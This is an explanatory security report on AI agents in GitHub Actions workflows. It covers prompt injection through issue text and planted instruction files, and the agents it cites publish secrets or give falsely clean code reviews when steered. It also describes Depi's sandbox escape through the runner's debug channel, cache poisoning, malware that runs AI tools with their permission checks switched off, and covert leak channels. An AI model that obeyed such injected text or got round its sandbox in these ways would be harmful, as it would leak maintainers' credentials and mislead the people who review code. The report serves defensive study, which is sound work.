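GitHub has changed the defaults several times in the past year. Since December 8, 2025, it has always taken pull_request_target workflows from the repository's default branch. Before that, a pull request against an old branch could start an outdated and possibly vulnerable version of the workflow (GitHub, *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025).

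In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of the checkout action, which blocks fetching a fork's pull request code in these privileged workflows unless the maintainer sets an option with "unsafe" in its name. GitHub scheduled the same change to older supported versions for July 16, but maintainers must manually upgrade workflows tied to an exact version. The check does not cover code that a script fetches by other means. It also does not screen text, so an agent that receives the proposed change in its prompt is as exposed to injected instructions as before.

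That month GitHub also introduced policies that let an organisation decide which events and which people can start workflows. By default, everyone with write access can start one (GitHub, 2026). The largest change relies on these policies. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that public repositories would block `pull_request_target` from that date, a month later than first planned, unless a policy explicitly allows it. Two-hour trial blocks on November 9 and 16 let maintainers see what would break. Private and internal repositories are exempt, but outsiders usually can't open pull requests there.

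The block should stop many forgotten, unreviewed workflows. Projects that rely on the event for agent reviews will probably allow it and carry the same risk as before, although someone will have had to make that decision.

Other events are outside the block. A workflow that starts when someone comments on an issue or pull request runs with the project's token and secrets, and on a public repository anyone with an account can usually comment. Fiedler and Larson put this event in the same class of risk as pull_request_target, and a comment started the elementary-data attack. Workflows that start when someone opens an issue work in much the same way. The 2026 default therefore does not cover the agent that labels bug reports, or an agent that a maintainer moves from the blocked event to a comment command. A workflow triggered by a comment has to check who wrote it before the agent starts.

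Even the strict pull_request rule only controls what GitHub sends to the job. If the job runs on a self-hosted machine, a stranger's code or a manipulated agent may still find an old registry login in the home directory, or request credentials for the machine's cloud role from the metadata service. For pull_request_target, GitHub advises isolating self-hosted machines from internal resources and never reusing them between runs. The same precautions make sense for any event an outsider can trigger.

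## How outsiders' text steers an agent

An outsider can manipulate an agent that triages bug reports or reviews contributions by getting it to read text that the model follows as an instruction. The harness still enforces the maintainer's rules, but the agent uses its permitted tools for the outsider's purpose. The outsider needs a GitHub account, and the most common attack only requires filing an issue.

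### From an issue title to a tool call

The issue-labelling workflow that Wang and colleagues took from OpenAI's Codex repository shows how an outsider's text reaches an agent. When a stranger submits an issue on GitHub, GitHub records the event, including the issue's title, and the event starts the workflow. The workflow file contains a prompt with a placeholder for the title, which GitHub fills in before the step runs. The harness then receives a single passage of text in which the maintainers' request to choose labels is followed directly by the stranger's words.

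The harness sends the outsider's text to the model with its own standing instructions and a list of available tools. When the model requests a tool, the harness checks whether the agent is permitted to take that action, but not whether the request originated in an outsider's text. Each result is added to the context and affects the model's next step, so a title that the model mistakes for an instruction can lead to a series of permitted tool calls.

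Wang and colleagues call this path Prompt-to-Agent. In December 2025 the security company Aikido published Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, which demonstrates theft by this path. It describes an issue-triage workflow in the repository of Google's Gemini CLI. The workflow put the issue's title and body into environment variables, the standard protection against script injection. This kept the shell from running the text as code, but the model still read it.

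The agent had a model key, a cloud token and a repository token that could edit issues. It had no general shell and could run only a short list of commands for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. Daelman's test issue began as a complaint about a login button and continued with text disguised as an addition to the project's instruction file. The agent then replaced the issue's description with the model key and the repository token. It needed only one of its permitted commands, which could both read the secrets and publish them.

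Aikido ran the test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Aikido advertises this as the first confirmed real-world demonstration that prompt injection can compromise build automation. The workflow was real, but no real project lost anything. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) had shown a related attack in August, where an issue led GitHub's Copilot agent to insert a backdoor into a project. That attack worked only if a maintainer assigned the issue to Copilot, so Trail of Bits also tried to make the attack hard to notice.

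### When a script acts on the answer

The labelling workflow had a second weakness, in the script that attached the labels the agent chose. An outsider's text in the issue could influence the agent's answer, which determined what the script did. Wang and colleagues call this path Prompt-to-Script. A reviewer who read the script alone would see no outsider's text in it, because it doesn't refer to the issue's title or body.

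In the labelling case, the script could do little harm beyond attaching the wrong labels. A template that GitHub offered for summarising new issues was more dangerous. It used AI Inference, a GitHub action that sends a prompt to a language model and returns the answer. A later step put the summary between quotation marks in a shell command that posted it as a comment. GitHub inserted the summary before the shell read the command, so a quotation mark in the summary could end the quoted text early and make the shell treat the rest as commands. Those commands could read the repository token, which was in that step's environment.

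The attack on this template did not require the model to have any tools. The attacker only had to get a particular string into a summary, and the script carried out the remaining steps. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but Wang and colleagues found 93 workflows that still used the old version.

Validating a model's output helps only if the check covers every part of it. Google's example workflow for scheduled issue triage had the model return issue numbers and labels. The workflow validated the labels but did not check that each issue number belonged to the batch being triaged, so text in one issue could change the labels on another. More than 100 workflows had adopted this example or a close variant by the time Google fixed it.

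Removing an agent's tools therefore addresses Prompt-to-Agent, but Prompt-to-Script remains until something checks the agent's answer before a script uses it. A fixed list of allowed values is a good check for labels. Free-text summaries are harder to validate, so the script should at least treat them only as data, as GitHub's corrected template does.

### How many workflows are vulnerable

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published the largest count so far. They collected 13,392 workflows that used an AI-assisted action, from 10,792 repositories, and built a program to search them by taint analysis. The program marks every value that an outsider can write, tracks where it goes, and raises an alert if it reaches a sensitive operation.

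Nobody can trace how a phrase in a prompt affects a language model's answer, so once marked text enters the prompt, the program marks the whole answer too. It then discards paths that an outsider cannot start, such as those in workflows that run only for maintainers. Telling the model in the prompt to ignore injected instructions does not count as protection, because the model reads that sentence alongside the attack.

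The program flagged 519 workflows. The researchers reviewed each by hand and judged 496 exploitable, about 3.7% of the workflows they had collected. Of these, 343 were previously unknown. Others had already reported the remaining 153, which were still unfixed.

"Exploitable" here means that the path is open to an outsider with no special access. The researchers did not attack these projects, so the figure does not show how often a particular model would follow the injected text. The figure may also be too low, because when the researchers checked 400 alerts that other scanners had raised and theirs had not, they found 13 real vulnerabilities.

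An issue's title or body was a source of outsiders' text in 86.5% of the 496 vulnerable workflows. Prompt-to-Script appeared in 419 workflows and Prompt-to-Agent in 103, with 26 showing both. AI Inference, which Wang and colleagues class as a plain language-model action rather than an agent, accounted for 393. Most of the vulnerable workflows thus involved a model that could only return text and a script that treated the text as trusted input, so a security team that looked only for agents with shells would miss them.

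Wang and colleagues ran four existing scanners, including GitHub's CodeQL, and none caught more than 78 of the 496 cases. The scanners could trace outsiders' text into a prompt but not onward through the model's answer.

The figures are less informative about stolen secrets. The outsider could influence a write to GitHub in 78.8% of the cases, and the running of a shell or other tool in 61.9%. A write to GitHub might apply a wrong label or publish a key, depending on what the job has access to. Only four cases involved a direct network connection to somewhere else, but a public comment can leak a secret just as well.

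Many of these workflows are probably still vulnerable. The researchers prioritized 187 of the new cases, in repositories that had GitHub stars or a successful workflow run. The repositories in 102 of those cases offered no private way to report a vulnerability. The researchers formally reported the other 85. By publication, they had received 26 responses, and 24 cases had been accepted or fixed.

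### Who may start the agent

An outsider's text cannot steer an agent if the agent never runs on it. Wang and colleagues found 881 workflows in which such text could reach a model, before filtering out the protected ones. An effective check on who had started the run protected 362 of them. The action itself supplied a check in 335 workflows, and the workflow's author had added one in only 56 (29 had both).

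Of the 1,033 actions that the team analysed, only 21 gave maintainers explicit control over who may invoke them. That is under 3%, even excluding the 301 that turned out to contain no language model. Two of these 21, Claude Code Action and Codex Action, refuse callers who lack write access to the repository unless a maintainer changes a setting.

Those defaults seem to matter a good deal. Claude Code Action appeared in 5,212 of the collected workflows, and 13 of those, or about 0.2%, were confirmed cases. The share was about 3% for Codex Action. For Gemini CLI Action and AI Inference, which had no such control, the shares were roughly 13% and 49%. The comparison is crude, because people use these actions for different jobs and many copied the same faulty template, but the differences are large.

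A maintainer who wants an agent to triage public bug reports has to let people without write access trigger it, because those who report bugs rarely have that access. OpenAI's labelling workflow let anyone trigger it for that reason. Daelman calls the equivalent setting in Claude Code Action extremely dangerous, and writes that an attacker who could trigger a workflow with it could almost always obtain a privileged repository token. For Codex, Daelman found that an attack also required a second setting to be misconfigured. By default, that setting removes the agent's administrator rights.

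The check on who may call an agent can be faulty. In June 2026 the security researcher RyotaK reported that Claude Code Action trusted any GitHub App as a caller. Anyone can register a GitHub App, which is a program with its own identity on GitHub, so the check did not block outsiders.

For public workflows, Wang and colleagues suggest putting the issue's number in the prompt instead of its text, and having the agent look up the text with a restricted command. This separates the maintainers' words from the outsider's, which may help the model tell them apart. But the agent still reads the text, and Daelman reports that an outsider could obtain the token even when Claude fetched their text with its own tools.

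Isbarov and colleagues later got a different result. They tried to steal the repository token through an issue in a Claude triage workflow that was open to everyone, and failed with all three Claude models they used. The two teams used different attacks at different times, and Anthropic may have strengthened the harness or the models in between. A failed attack is also weaker evidence than a successful one, since it rules out only that attack.

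### Instructions in the project's own files

Many projects keep a file of guidance for agents, such as how to run the tests or which conventions the code follows. Claude Code looks for a file called CLAUDE.md, Codex for AGENTS.md and Gemini CLI for GEMINI.md. The harness loads this file before the agent starts its task and presents it to the model as the owner's instructions. Anthropic's action includes an instruction to "always read and follow" it. The file would be of little use if the agent ignored it.

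The harness reads the agent's instruction file from whatever code is on the machine. When a workflow reviews a pull request, the checkout step normally fetches the project as it would look after the merge, including every file the contributor added or changed. This allows config-file injection, in which an outsider puts an instruction file in a pull request and so writes the instructions for the agent that reviews it, before anyone has accepted the change.

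Running the workflow under the restricted `pull_request` event only partly protects against a contributor's file that steers the agent. The event keeps a stored model key out of reach, but the file still directs how the agent uses whatever access the job has. The agent can still publish the repository token if its tools let it post, or give a bad change a good review.

Better models do not straightforwardly solve the problem. A model can learn to distrust instructions in a pull request's description, which should not contain any, but an instruction file is meant to contain them. Once the harness has loaded an outsider's file as the owner's, the model can judge the instructions only by their content, and a plausible one may look just like an instruction from the owner.

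The number of such files is also growing. Isbarov and colleagues note that Gemini CLI loads custom commands from a second type of file and that Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in two programming languages, but they did not test either as a route for attack. A maintainer who blocks these files by name may need to add to the list after the next update.

### Testing the attacks on live workflows

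Isbarov and colleagues used GitInject, a program that attacks real workflows in repositories the team owns, to compare these routes. For each run, it creates a new public repository, installs the workflow under test and places the attack in a pull request, an issue or a file. It then triggers the event through GitHub, which starts a real build machine and a real agent. When the workflow finishes, GitInject checks the repository for the attack's result, such as a token in a comment, and then deletes the repository.

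This check examines what happened in the repository, so a manipulated agent cannot affect the verdict by misreporting what it did. An attack that distorts a code review leaves no trace there, because it succeeds when the reviewer fails to give a warning. For those attacks, a language model judged the review, and the researchers then checked every verdict themselves.

The researchers ran eleven attacks against five workflows from four providers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, which makes a coding agent of the same name. Not every attack suited every workflow, so they tested 23 combinations. Fifteen succeeded with at least one model, and every provider was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated high severity. Four of the 15 only ran up the owner's bill, by making the agent process and write as much text as possible. On Claude Opus 4.7, this cost the owner $1.11 per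 pull request.

Some conclusions changed when the researchers ran real workflows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed an attack in which a failing test prints an error message containing instructions, and an agent that repairs failed builds reads the message in the log. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, where the agent moved a release marker to unreviewed code. The workflow never started from an outsider's fork, because GitHub omits information that the workflow checks first. The researchers dropped the attack from their results.

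Simulations can also miss attacks that work. The team ran 69 attack routes through three existing simulators and compared the results with live runs, in which 14 of the routes had worked. The best simulator missed ten of those 14, and the other two missed all of them.

The main comparison put the same instructions either in the text of the pull request or in a project instruction file. The table counts attacks, each of which the researchers ran five times. The middle column also includes attacks through issues.

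| Model | Succeeded through pull request or issue text | Succeeded through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

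Six of the nine models refused everything that arrived as ordinary text, but seven followed the instruction file. The clearest example is the theft of the Gemini model key. A request for it in the pull request's text failed in all five runs with each of the three Gemini models, while the same request in GEMINI.md succeeded in all five. The key's location and the agent's tools were the same in both cases.

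The second instruction-file attack targeted the agent's judgement. The pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw in how it compared tokens. It also added an instruction file that told the agent not to comment on such comparisons because a separate security team reviewed them. Claude wrote that the comparison was fine and mentioned only unrelated matters. Without the file, it pointed out the flaw. No secret leaves the machine in this attack, but a project that relies on the review could merge code that steals one later.

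Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the tested instructions in both files, although earlier models from the same companies had followed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, obeyed both files, which suggests that newer models do not necessarily solve the problem. Isbarov and colleagues could not tell whether training, general capability or the harness's instructions made the difference. All three companies have released newer models since, but a workflow runs whichever model its maintainer chose, which may well be an older or cheaper one.

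### How much five runs can show

Five failures in a row are weak evidence that an attack cannot work. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time would still fail in all five runs about 77% of the time. Isbarov and colleagues report 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate the range for a proportion from a small sample. If an attack fails in all *n* runs, the top of the range is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), where *z* is about 1.96. For five runs this gives 43.4%, and it would take 73 straight failures to bring it below 5%. Likewise, an attack that succeeded in all five runs might have a true success rate as low as 56.6%.

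The difference between the two places is much more certain than either success rate alone. If the Gemini request had the same chance *p* of success in the pull request's text as in the file, the probability of five failures in the text and five successes in the file would be (1 − *p*)^5 × *p*^5, which is at most about 0.1%. This assumes independent runs, but the same split appeared with all three Gemini models.

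The results also did not depend on exact wording, at least in one workflow. The researchers had a model rewrite each of two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in ten ways. Every rewrite worked when placed in the instruction file and failed when placed in the pull request's text.

They then repeated two attacks against Claude on GitLab and Hugging Face. The results on GitLab were the same as on GitHub. On Hugging Face, the instruction file again worked every time, but so did token theft through the pull request's text, which had failed on GitHub and GitLab. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent treats both kinds of text as equally authoritative, though they did not confirm this. A model that resists an attack on one platform may therefore not resist it on another.

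### Attempts against real projects

The successful attacks described so far were demonstrations on repositories that the researchers controlled, but outsiders have also tried to manipulate agents in real projects. Microsoft (2026) began its study of Claude Code Action after its researchers saw prompt injection attempts in public repositories that used several vendors' agents. Some attackers had put their instructions in HTML comments, which GitHub leaves out when it displays an issue but passes to the agent with the rest of the text. A maintainer who reads such an issue in a browser can therefore miss the instructions and hand the issue to an agent.

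At least one real campaign has used config-file injection. AppSec Adventures' *hackerbot-claw* (2026) summarises a report by the security company StepSecurity on an autonomous AI bot that attacked workflows in major open-source projects for a week in February and March 2026. One of the bot's five techniques was to plant altered configuration files for Claude Code reviewers. The others exploited ordinary workflow flaws, such as scripts that ran part of a branch name or file name as code. InfoQ (2026) attributes two of the attacks to script injection.

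In the campaign's worst incident, the attacker stole a personal access token. The theft provides little evidence about config-file injection, because four of the five techniques did not need an agent to follow any instructions.

A larger campaign in September resembled an attack on agents but was not one. Researchers at the security company Radware found it while studying prompt injection on GitHub. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026), citing The Register's report of October 29, reports that someone used 74 GitHub accounts, many of them probably hijacked, to post at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments. Of these, 77 appeared within 43 minutes on September 1. The headline of a November post by rulestack (2026) described 83 hidden commands aimed at 61 repositories.

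These posts also hid text in HTML comments, but the text contained shell commands meant for scripts that paste an issue's text into a command line, not instructions for a model. If a command ran, it collected the machine's environment variables and tried to send them to the attacker's server.

Radware found evidence in workflow logs that the command ran in two cases. The company could not establish whether the attacker gained write access, changed any code or reached the projects' users, so it is unknown whether any of the attempts led to a damaging theft.

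The best-documented harm from a manipulated agent in a real project is the February 2026 attack on Cline. According to Wang and colleagues, text injected into an issue was the first step in an attack that ended with an unauthorised release of the software.

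## How malicious code takes over an agent or its machine

The agent that read Cline's issues had no publishing token, so injected text alone could not have led to a release. The attacker also had to run code in a job that had one. Once an attacker's code runs on a machine, any agent there is compromised. The code usually has the same credentials and open network access as the agent, and it can read the disk and contact a server without going through the harness. The model's resistance to persuasion then matters only if the malware tries to use the model.

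Among the best-known attacks, only two gained access by manipulating an agent. One was the attack on Cline, and the other was a demonstration against OpenAI's Codex repository that the security company Depi published in November 2026. The malware in the Nx packages of August 2025 called AI tools on its victims' machines, but only after it was already running there. No agent took part in the compromise of tj-actions/changed-files in March 2025 or in the wfx-loot campaign of November 2026.

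### Where the code comes from

Many package managers let a package run a script on the machine that installs it. A test job may install hundreds of packages, and anyone who steals the publishing token for one of them can run code in that job. Third-party CI actions carry a similar risk.

An attacker can also tamper with the agent's own program, plugins and libraries. In July 2025 someone inserted malicious code into the Amazon Q Developer extension, a plugin that connects a code editor to Amazon's coding agent. According to *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, the code was meant to start the agent with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The attacker got the command wrong, and Amazon reported that it did not run successfully in customers' environments.

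LiteLLM is a library for calling language models from different companies. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), attackers stole GitHub tokens using a LiteLLM master key that nobody had revoked. They then published a release on PyPI that stole credentials and installed a backdoor.

How much the code can take depends on where it runs. If an agent installs a malicious package through a sandboxed shell, the package's script runs in the sandbox and can reach only what the sandbox allows. If an earlier step in the job installed the package, the script ran outside any sandbox that the harness later set up. A malicious library loaded by the harness has the most access, because it runs in the process that holds the model key and decides which tool calls to permit.

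### tj-actions and its moved version tags

The action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a pull request changes. More than 23,000 repositories used it, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

Workflows usually refer to an action by a version tag, a label that points to one commit in the action's repository. Anyone with write access to the repository can move the tag to another commit. On March 14, 2025, an attacker pointed the changed-files action's tags at a malicious commit. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, reported that all 361 tags were altered. Workflows that used the tag of an old, trusted version therefore got the new code at their next run, although nobody had edited them. Workflows that named an exact commit, a practice called pinning, kept the code they had.

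The malicious code searched the runner's memory for values that GitHub had marked as secret. It then printed them in the job's log, encoded so that GitHub's masking did not detect them. In a public repository, anyone could read that log. SecurityWeek reported that StepSecurity had found no evidence that the code sent the secrets anywhere else.

The attacker may have got in through another action, reviewdog/action-setup. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, called an earlier compromise of that action a potential cause. SecurityWeek reported that Palo Alto Networks later concluded it was the root cause, and found that the attacker had first targeted the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase but could not use Coinbase's secrets or publish packages.

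The attack exposed 23,000 repositories, but far fewer leaked anything. A repository leaked a secret only if a workflow ran during the attack, used one of the altered tags and had a secret in memory. The security companies GitGuardian and Endor Labs each tried to count these cases. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports Endor Labs' figures.

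| Stage | GitGuardian's count | Endor Labs' count |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the action | About 14,000 repositories | 5,416 repositories |
| Ran a relevant workflow during the attack | 1,104 workflow runs | 614 repositories |
| Affected | 276 runs with signs of the attack | 218 repositories that leaked secrets |

The two companies counted different things, so the rows don't match exactly, but both found a steep drop at each stage. Endor Labs' 218 repositories are 4% of the ones it found that referred to the action and about 1% of the 23,000.

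Most of the leaked secrets were also short-lived. Of the 603 that GitGuardian found, 466 were repository tokens, which stop working when the job ends. An attacker collecting them from public logs would usually have been too late to use them. GitGuardian thinks this suggests that the attacker may have been targeting one particular repository rather than trying to steal secrets from many. When the company tested the secrets, it could verify only 1% as still valid. By then many owners had deleted their logs and presumably replaced their keys, so more than 1% may have worked on the day of the attack.

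### Nx, where malware called AI tools

Nx is a build tool with about six million installations a week. In August 2025 an attacker stole its publishing token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The theft did not involve an agent. According to the project's own account, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), a workflow that checked pull request titles inserted each title into a shell command. The workflow ran under `pull_request_target`, and its token could change the repository because the project still had GitHub's old default permissions.

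The attacker opened a pull request whose title ran as code and captured this token, then used it to create a branch with an altered build script and start the project's publishing workflow on that branch. The workflow ran the script with access to the npm token, and the script sent the npm token out. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) adds that the maintainers had already removed the faulty workflow from the main branch, but a copy on older branches still worked. In December 2025, GitHub began taking such workflows only from the default branch, a change that would have stopped that copy from running.

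The attacker then published malicious versions of several Nx packages, which stayed on npm for four hours. When installed, the packages collected GitHub and npm tokens and other credentials, and uploaded them to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. Wiz found in *s1ngularity's Aftermath* that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed. Many were developers working on their own computers, but the malware also ran on some build machines.

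The malware also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with its permission checks switched off and had it write a list of files that might contain secrets. The malware would then upload the listed files using ordinary code rather than the AI tool.

This part of the attack mostly failed. GitGuardian (2025) examined 366 systems on which the malware had targeted AI tools, and only 95 had produced the list. GitGuardian suggests that many of the tools refused, and some explicitly declined to help collect credentials. In Wiz's more detailed breakdown, refusals played a smaller role. Claude refused in almost a quarter of cases and Gemini less often, but Gemini's default restriction to its working folder also stopped nearly a quarter of its searches. Other tools had no credit left or were badly configured. Many searches covered only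 Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

The attacker rewrote the request twice during the few hours of the attack. One version described the search as an authorised security test, which appears to have caused more refusals.

Wiz estimates that the AI tools led to a successful theft in under a quarter of cases. The roughly 20,000 files stolen this way contained fewer than 100 valid secrets, whereas GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct secrets in all the stolen data, about half of them still valid. A model's refusal gave the victim little protection, because the same malware stole the GitHub token with ordinary code that didn't depend on the model.

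Wiz also argues that the attackers could have done just as well without AI by writing and testing the search program in advance. A request in plain English might get past a scanner that looks for known malicious code, but Wiz suspects that the attackers mainly liked the novelty. That seems right for 2025. A current model would probably search much better if it complied with the request, so the low yield may not be a good guide to the next attack of this kind.

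Two days later, an attacker used the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 such repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. GitGuardian found 82,901 further secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid.

### Cline, from an issue title to a release

Cline's *Post-mortem* of the attack on the company begins on December 21, 2025, when Cline added a workflow in which Claude triaged new issues. Any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, and Claude had shell access, so an issue's title could lead it to run an outsider's code on the build machine.

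The workflow seemed low-risk because its repository token could read code and edit issues but not change code, and the job had no publishing credentials. Cline's nightly release workflow had those credentials, but it ran on a different machine. Only the cache connected the two workflows.

A job saves a folder to the cache under a name, called a key. When a later job requests that key, GitHub copies the saved folder onto the new machine. GitHub separates caches by branch, but at the time it did not separate them by workflow or by a job's permissions. Workflows that start when someone opens an issue run on the default branch, as did Cline's nightly release, so the triage job and the release shared a cache. The triage job could write to that cache even though its repository token could not write code, because the token's permissions do not control access to the cache. Any code running in the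 job could use the cache, even though the triage workflow itself never did.

An attacker still has to replace the right files, and GitHub does not let a job overwrite an existing cache entry. But GitHub deletes entries once a repository's cache passes 10 gigabytes. Cline explains that an attacker could fill the cache until GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then save altered files under the keys that the release workflow would request. The next nightly job would restore those files and run them with access to the publishing secrets. This attack, called cache poisoning, is hard to spot in review because neither workflow file contains an obvious mistake, and the release job runs the altered files as if an earlier build had produced them.

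Adnan Khan, who had demonstrated the technique in 2024, reported Cline's vulnerability privately on January 1, 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan published it on February 9, then removed the triage workflow within thirty minutes and began replacing its credentials. But someone deleted the wrong npm token. The exposed token still worked, although the management page Cline used to check the deletion showed no active tokens.

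On February 17 an unknown party used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Apart from the version number, the only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project, alongside the program. Cline compared the release with the previous version and found the program itself identical. The release stayed up for about eight hours.

The middle of this chain is less well documented than the beginning and end. Cline describes the cache steps as something an attacker could do, but doesn't say who took the token or when. It does credit Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly workflows. The outcome was mild only because the attacker chose a harmless change. Cline's program is a coding agent, so a malicious version would have compromised the agents of everyone who installed it.

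Cline has since removed its AI triage workflows and stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. In its post-mortem, Cline wrote that giving a shell to a model that reads outsiders' text is equivalent to giving every GitHub user a shell. This overstates how reliably injection works, but it is a sensible assumption when deciding what else such a job may access. GitHub's read-only rule of June 2026 should now block attacks through the cache by default.

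### Depi's demonstration against Codex

In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Depi researchers Worty and Madder (2026) tried a similar route to a package with millions of downloads a month. They started with the workflow that labelled issues in OpenAI's Codex repository, the same one that Wang and colleagues had used as their main example. Text in an issue led the agent to run shell commands, but a sandbox restricted their access to the network, other processes and the disk.

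The sandbox had left open a local debugging channel to GitHub's runner program. The researchers used it to read the runner's memory and obtained two credentials that were not in the agent's environment: the repository token and a token for the services that a job uses while it runs, including the cache. They planned to use these to poison the cache of a more privileged build job, and from there to gain OpenAI's publishing access for the Codex package on npm.

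Worty and Madder write that they could take control of the real package's publishing pipeline. Antipov (2026) is more cautious in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, reporting that Depi ran the commands and extracted the tokens in its own test environment and did not publish a malicious version. The escape worked when the sandbox let the agent write to its working folder, but OpenAI's public workflow used a stricter, read-only mode. GitHub's limit on cache writes could also have blocked a later step.

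The demonstration is therefore good evidence that a manipulated agent can reach the runner's secrets from a sandboxed shell, but weaker evidence that an outsider could have released a malicious Codex. OpenAI fixed the workflow by replacing the agent with a call to a model that cannot run commands, and paid Depi an initial reward of $1,000.

### Theft that spreads through packages

A thief with one publishing token can use it to steal others. A worm, a program that copies itself, automates this. When someone installs an infected package, the worm searches the machine for publishing credentials, adds itself to other packages those credentials give access to, and publishes new versions. Build machines are good targets because they install packages often and some hold publishing credentials.

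A worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm in this way in September 2025, about three weeks after the Nx attack. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm supply chain compromises* (2025) counts more than 500 compromised packages across three incidents, including Nx. In August 2026, a related worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, infected a code-generation tool named openapi-react-query-codegen. According to Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm*, the worm collected cloud credentials on installation and republished itself on npm, RubyGems and PyPI, the package registries for JavaScript, Ruby and Python.

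npm can attach provenance to a package, a signed statement of which workflow built it. The malicious Nx packages had none, because the thief published them directly with the stolen token, so the maintainers could tell that the packages had not come from their own build system. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found ten malicious versions of the code-generation tool, which were harder to recognise than the Nx packages because all ten had valid provenance. Malware that gets into a project's own workflow receives valid provenance because that workflow did build the package.

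GitHub Actions can spread the same worm. Zanki (2026), in *Re-Enabled GitHub Actions Expose Thousands of Repositories to Mini Shai-Hulud*, reports that two compromised actions became available again in September with their malicious tags still in place. As with tj-actions, the "thousands" in the title refers to repositories exposed to the malware, not those that lost secrets.

### wfx-loot and mass theft with stolen tokens

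In the largest recent campaign, which Aikido named wfx-loot, an attacker has used stolen GitHub tokens since November 10, 2026 to push malware into repositories, as a developer would push ordinary code. The attacker did not need a malicious package or a software flaw to get in. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) gives Aikido's count of 4,837 compromised accounts, which opened pull requests in 61,764 repositories.

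These pull requests only tested whether a token could write to the repository. According to StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom*, the attacker pushed the malware only where the token's permissions and the repository's setup allowed it to run. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports at least 1,835 confirmed cases, or about 3% of the repositories probed. The true number may be higher, because the malware has settings for private repositories, which outside researchers can't see.

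One stolen token can affect many projects. The attacker sent 10,431 of the probes to repositories that the compromised account did not own but could reach as a collaborator or organisation member. The attacker then added a script of about 1,500 lines to a workflow, an installation step or a shell script that the project's builds already ran. The added script collected the job's secrets, the runner's memory, cloud and SSH credentials, and tokens for AI tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and GitHub. It also created new ways into the victims' cloud accounts that still work after the owners replace every stolen token.

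The attacker usually reversed the change and deleted the record of the run within a minute, often leaving only a gap in the workflow's run numbers. Early copies sent the data to the attacker's own servers. On November 12, new copies switched to a Telegram chat, so blocking the published server addresses no longer stopped them.

The campaign also reached package registries, because some repositories publish new versions automatically. Zorz names a module for the Go language and a package on Packagist, the registry for PHP software. In the Go module, the malware was only in a workflow file, which does not run when someone builds the software. At least 50 of the compromised users appear to publish packages, but Aikido believes the attacker mainly wants secrets from build machines.

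An earlier campaign that autumn, Gheist, had much less success in public repositories. IntelFusions' *Hackers plant secret-dumping code in 13,500 GitHub branches* (2026), summarising research by Wiz, describes how the attacker used tokens from more than 850 accounts to plant a new workflow that printed a repository's secrets. Since July 28, GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them, and every public Gheist run that Wiz checked was still waiting for approval. Private repositories didn't have this protection, and some runs there finished.

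The hold evidently did not stop wfx-loot everywhere. This may be because wfx-loot often hid its code in a project's existing workflows and scripts, whereas Gheist added a new workflow on a new branch each time.

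## How secrets leave the machine

The wfx-loot malware needed a server or a chat to receive what it stole. A manipulated agent often has an easier route, because its ordinary work includes publishing things. Anything the machine can change and an outsider can observe is an outbound channel, even if it doesn't look like a message. Suppose a triage agent can only attach one of eight labels to each new public issue. Anyone can see its choice, which conveys three bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), so a manipulated agent could leak three bits of a secret with every issue it labels.

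### Four kinds of channel

The most obvious channel is a direct connection to a server the attacker controls. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, 19 of which sought secrets. In one of these, an issue on OpenAI's Codex repository contained text disguised as an update to the labelling agent's instructions, with instructions to contact a request-capture service, which shows its user every request it receives.

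A direct connection can carry whole files and leaves no trace on GitHub. The agent's written answer may also look normal. *Silent Egress* (2026) recorded network traffic to measure leaks and found that agents could send out sensitive data through tool calls that a check of their answers would miss.

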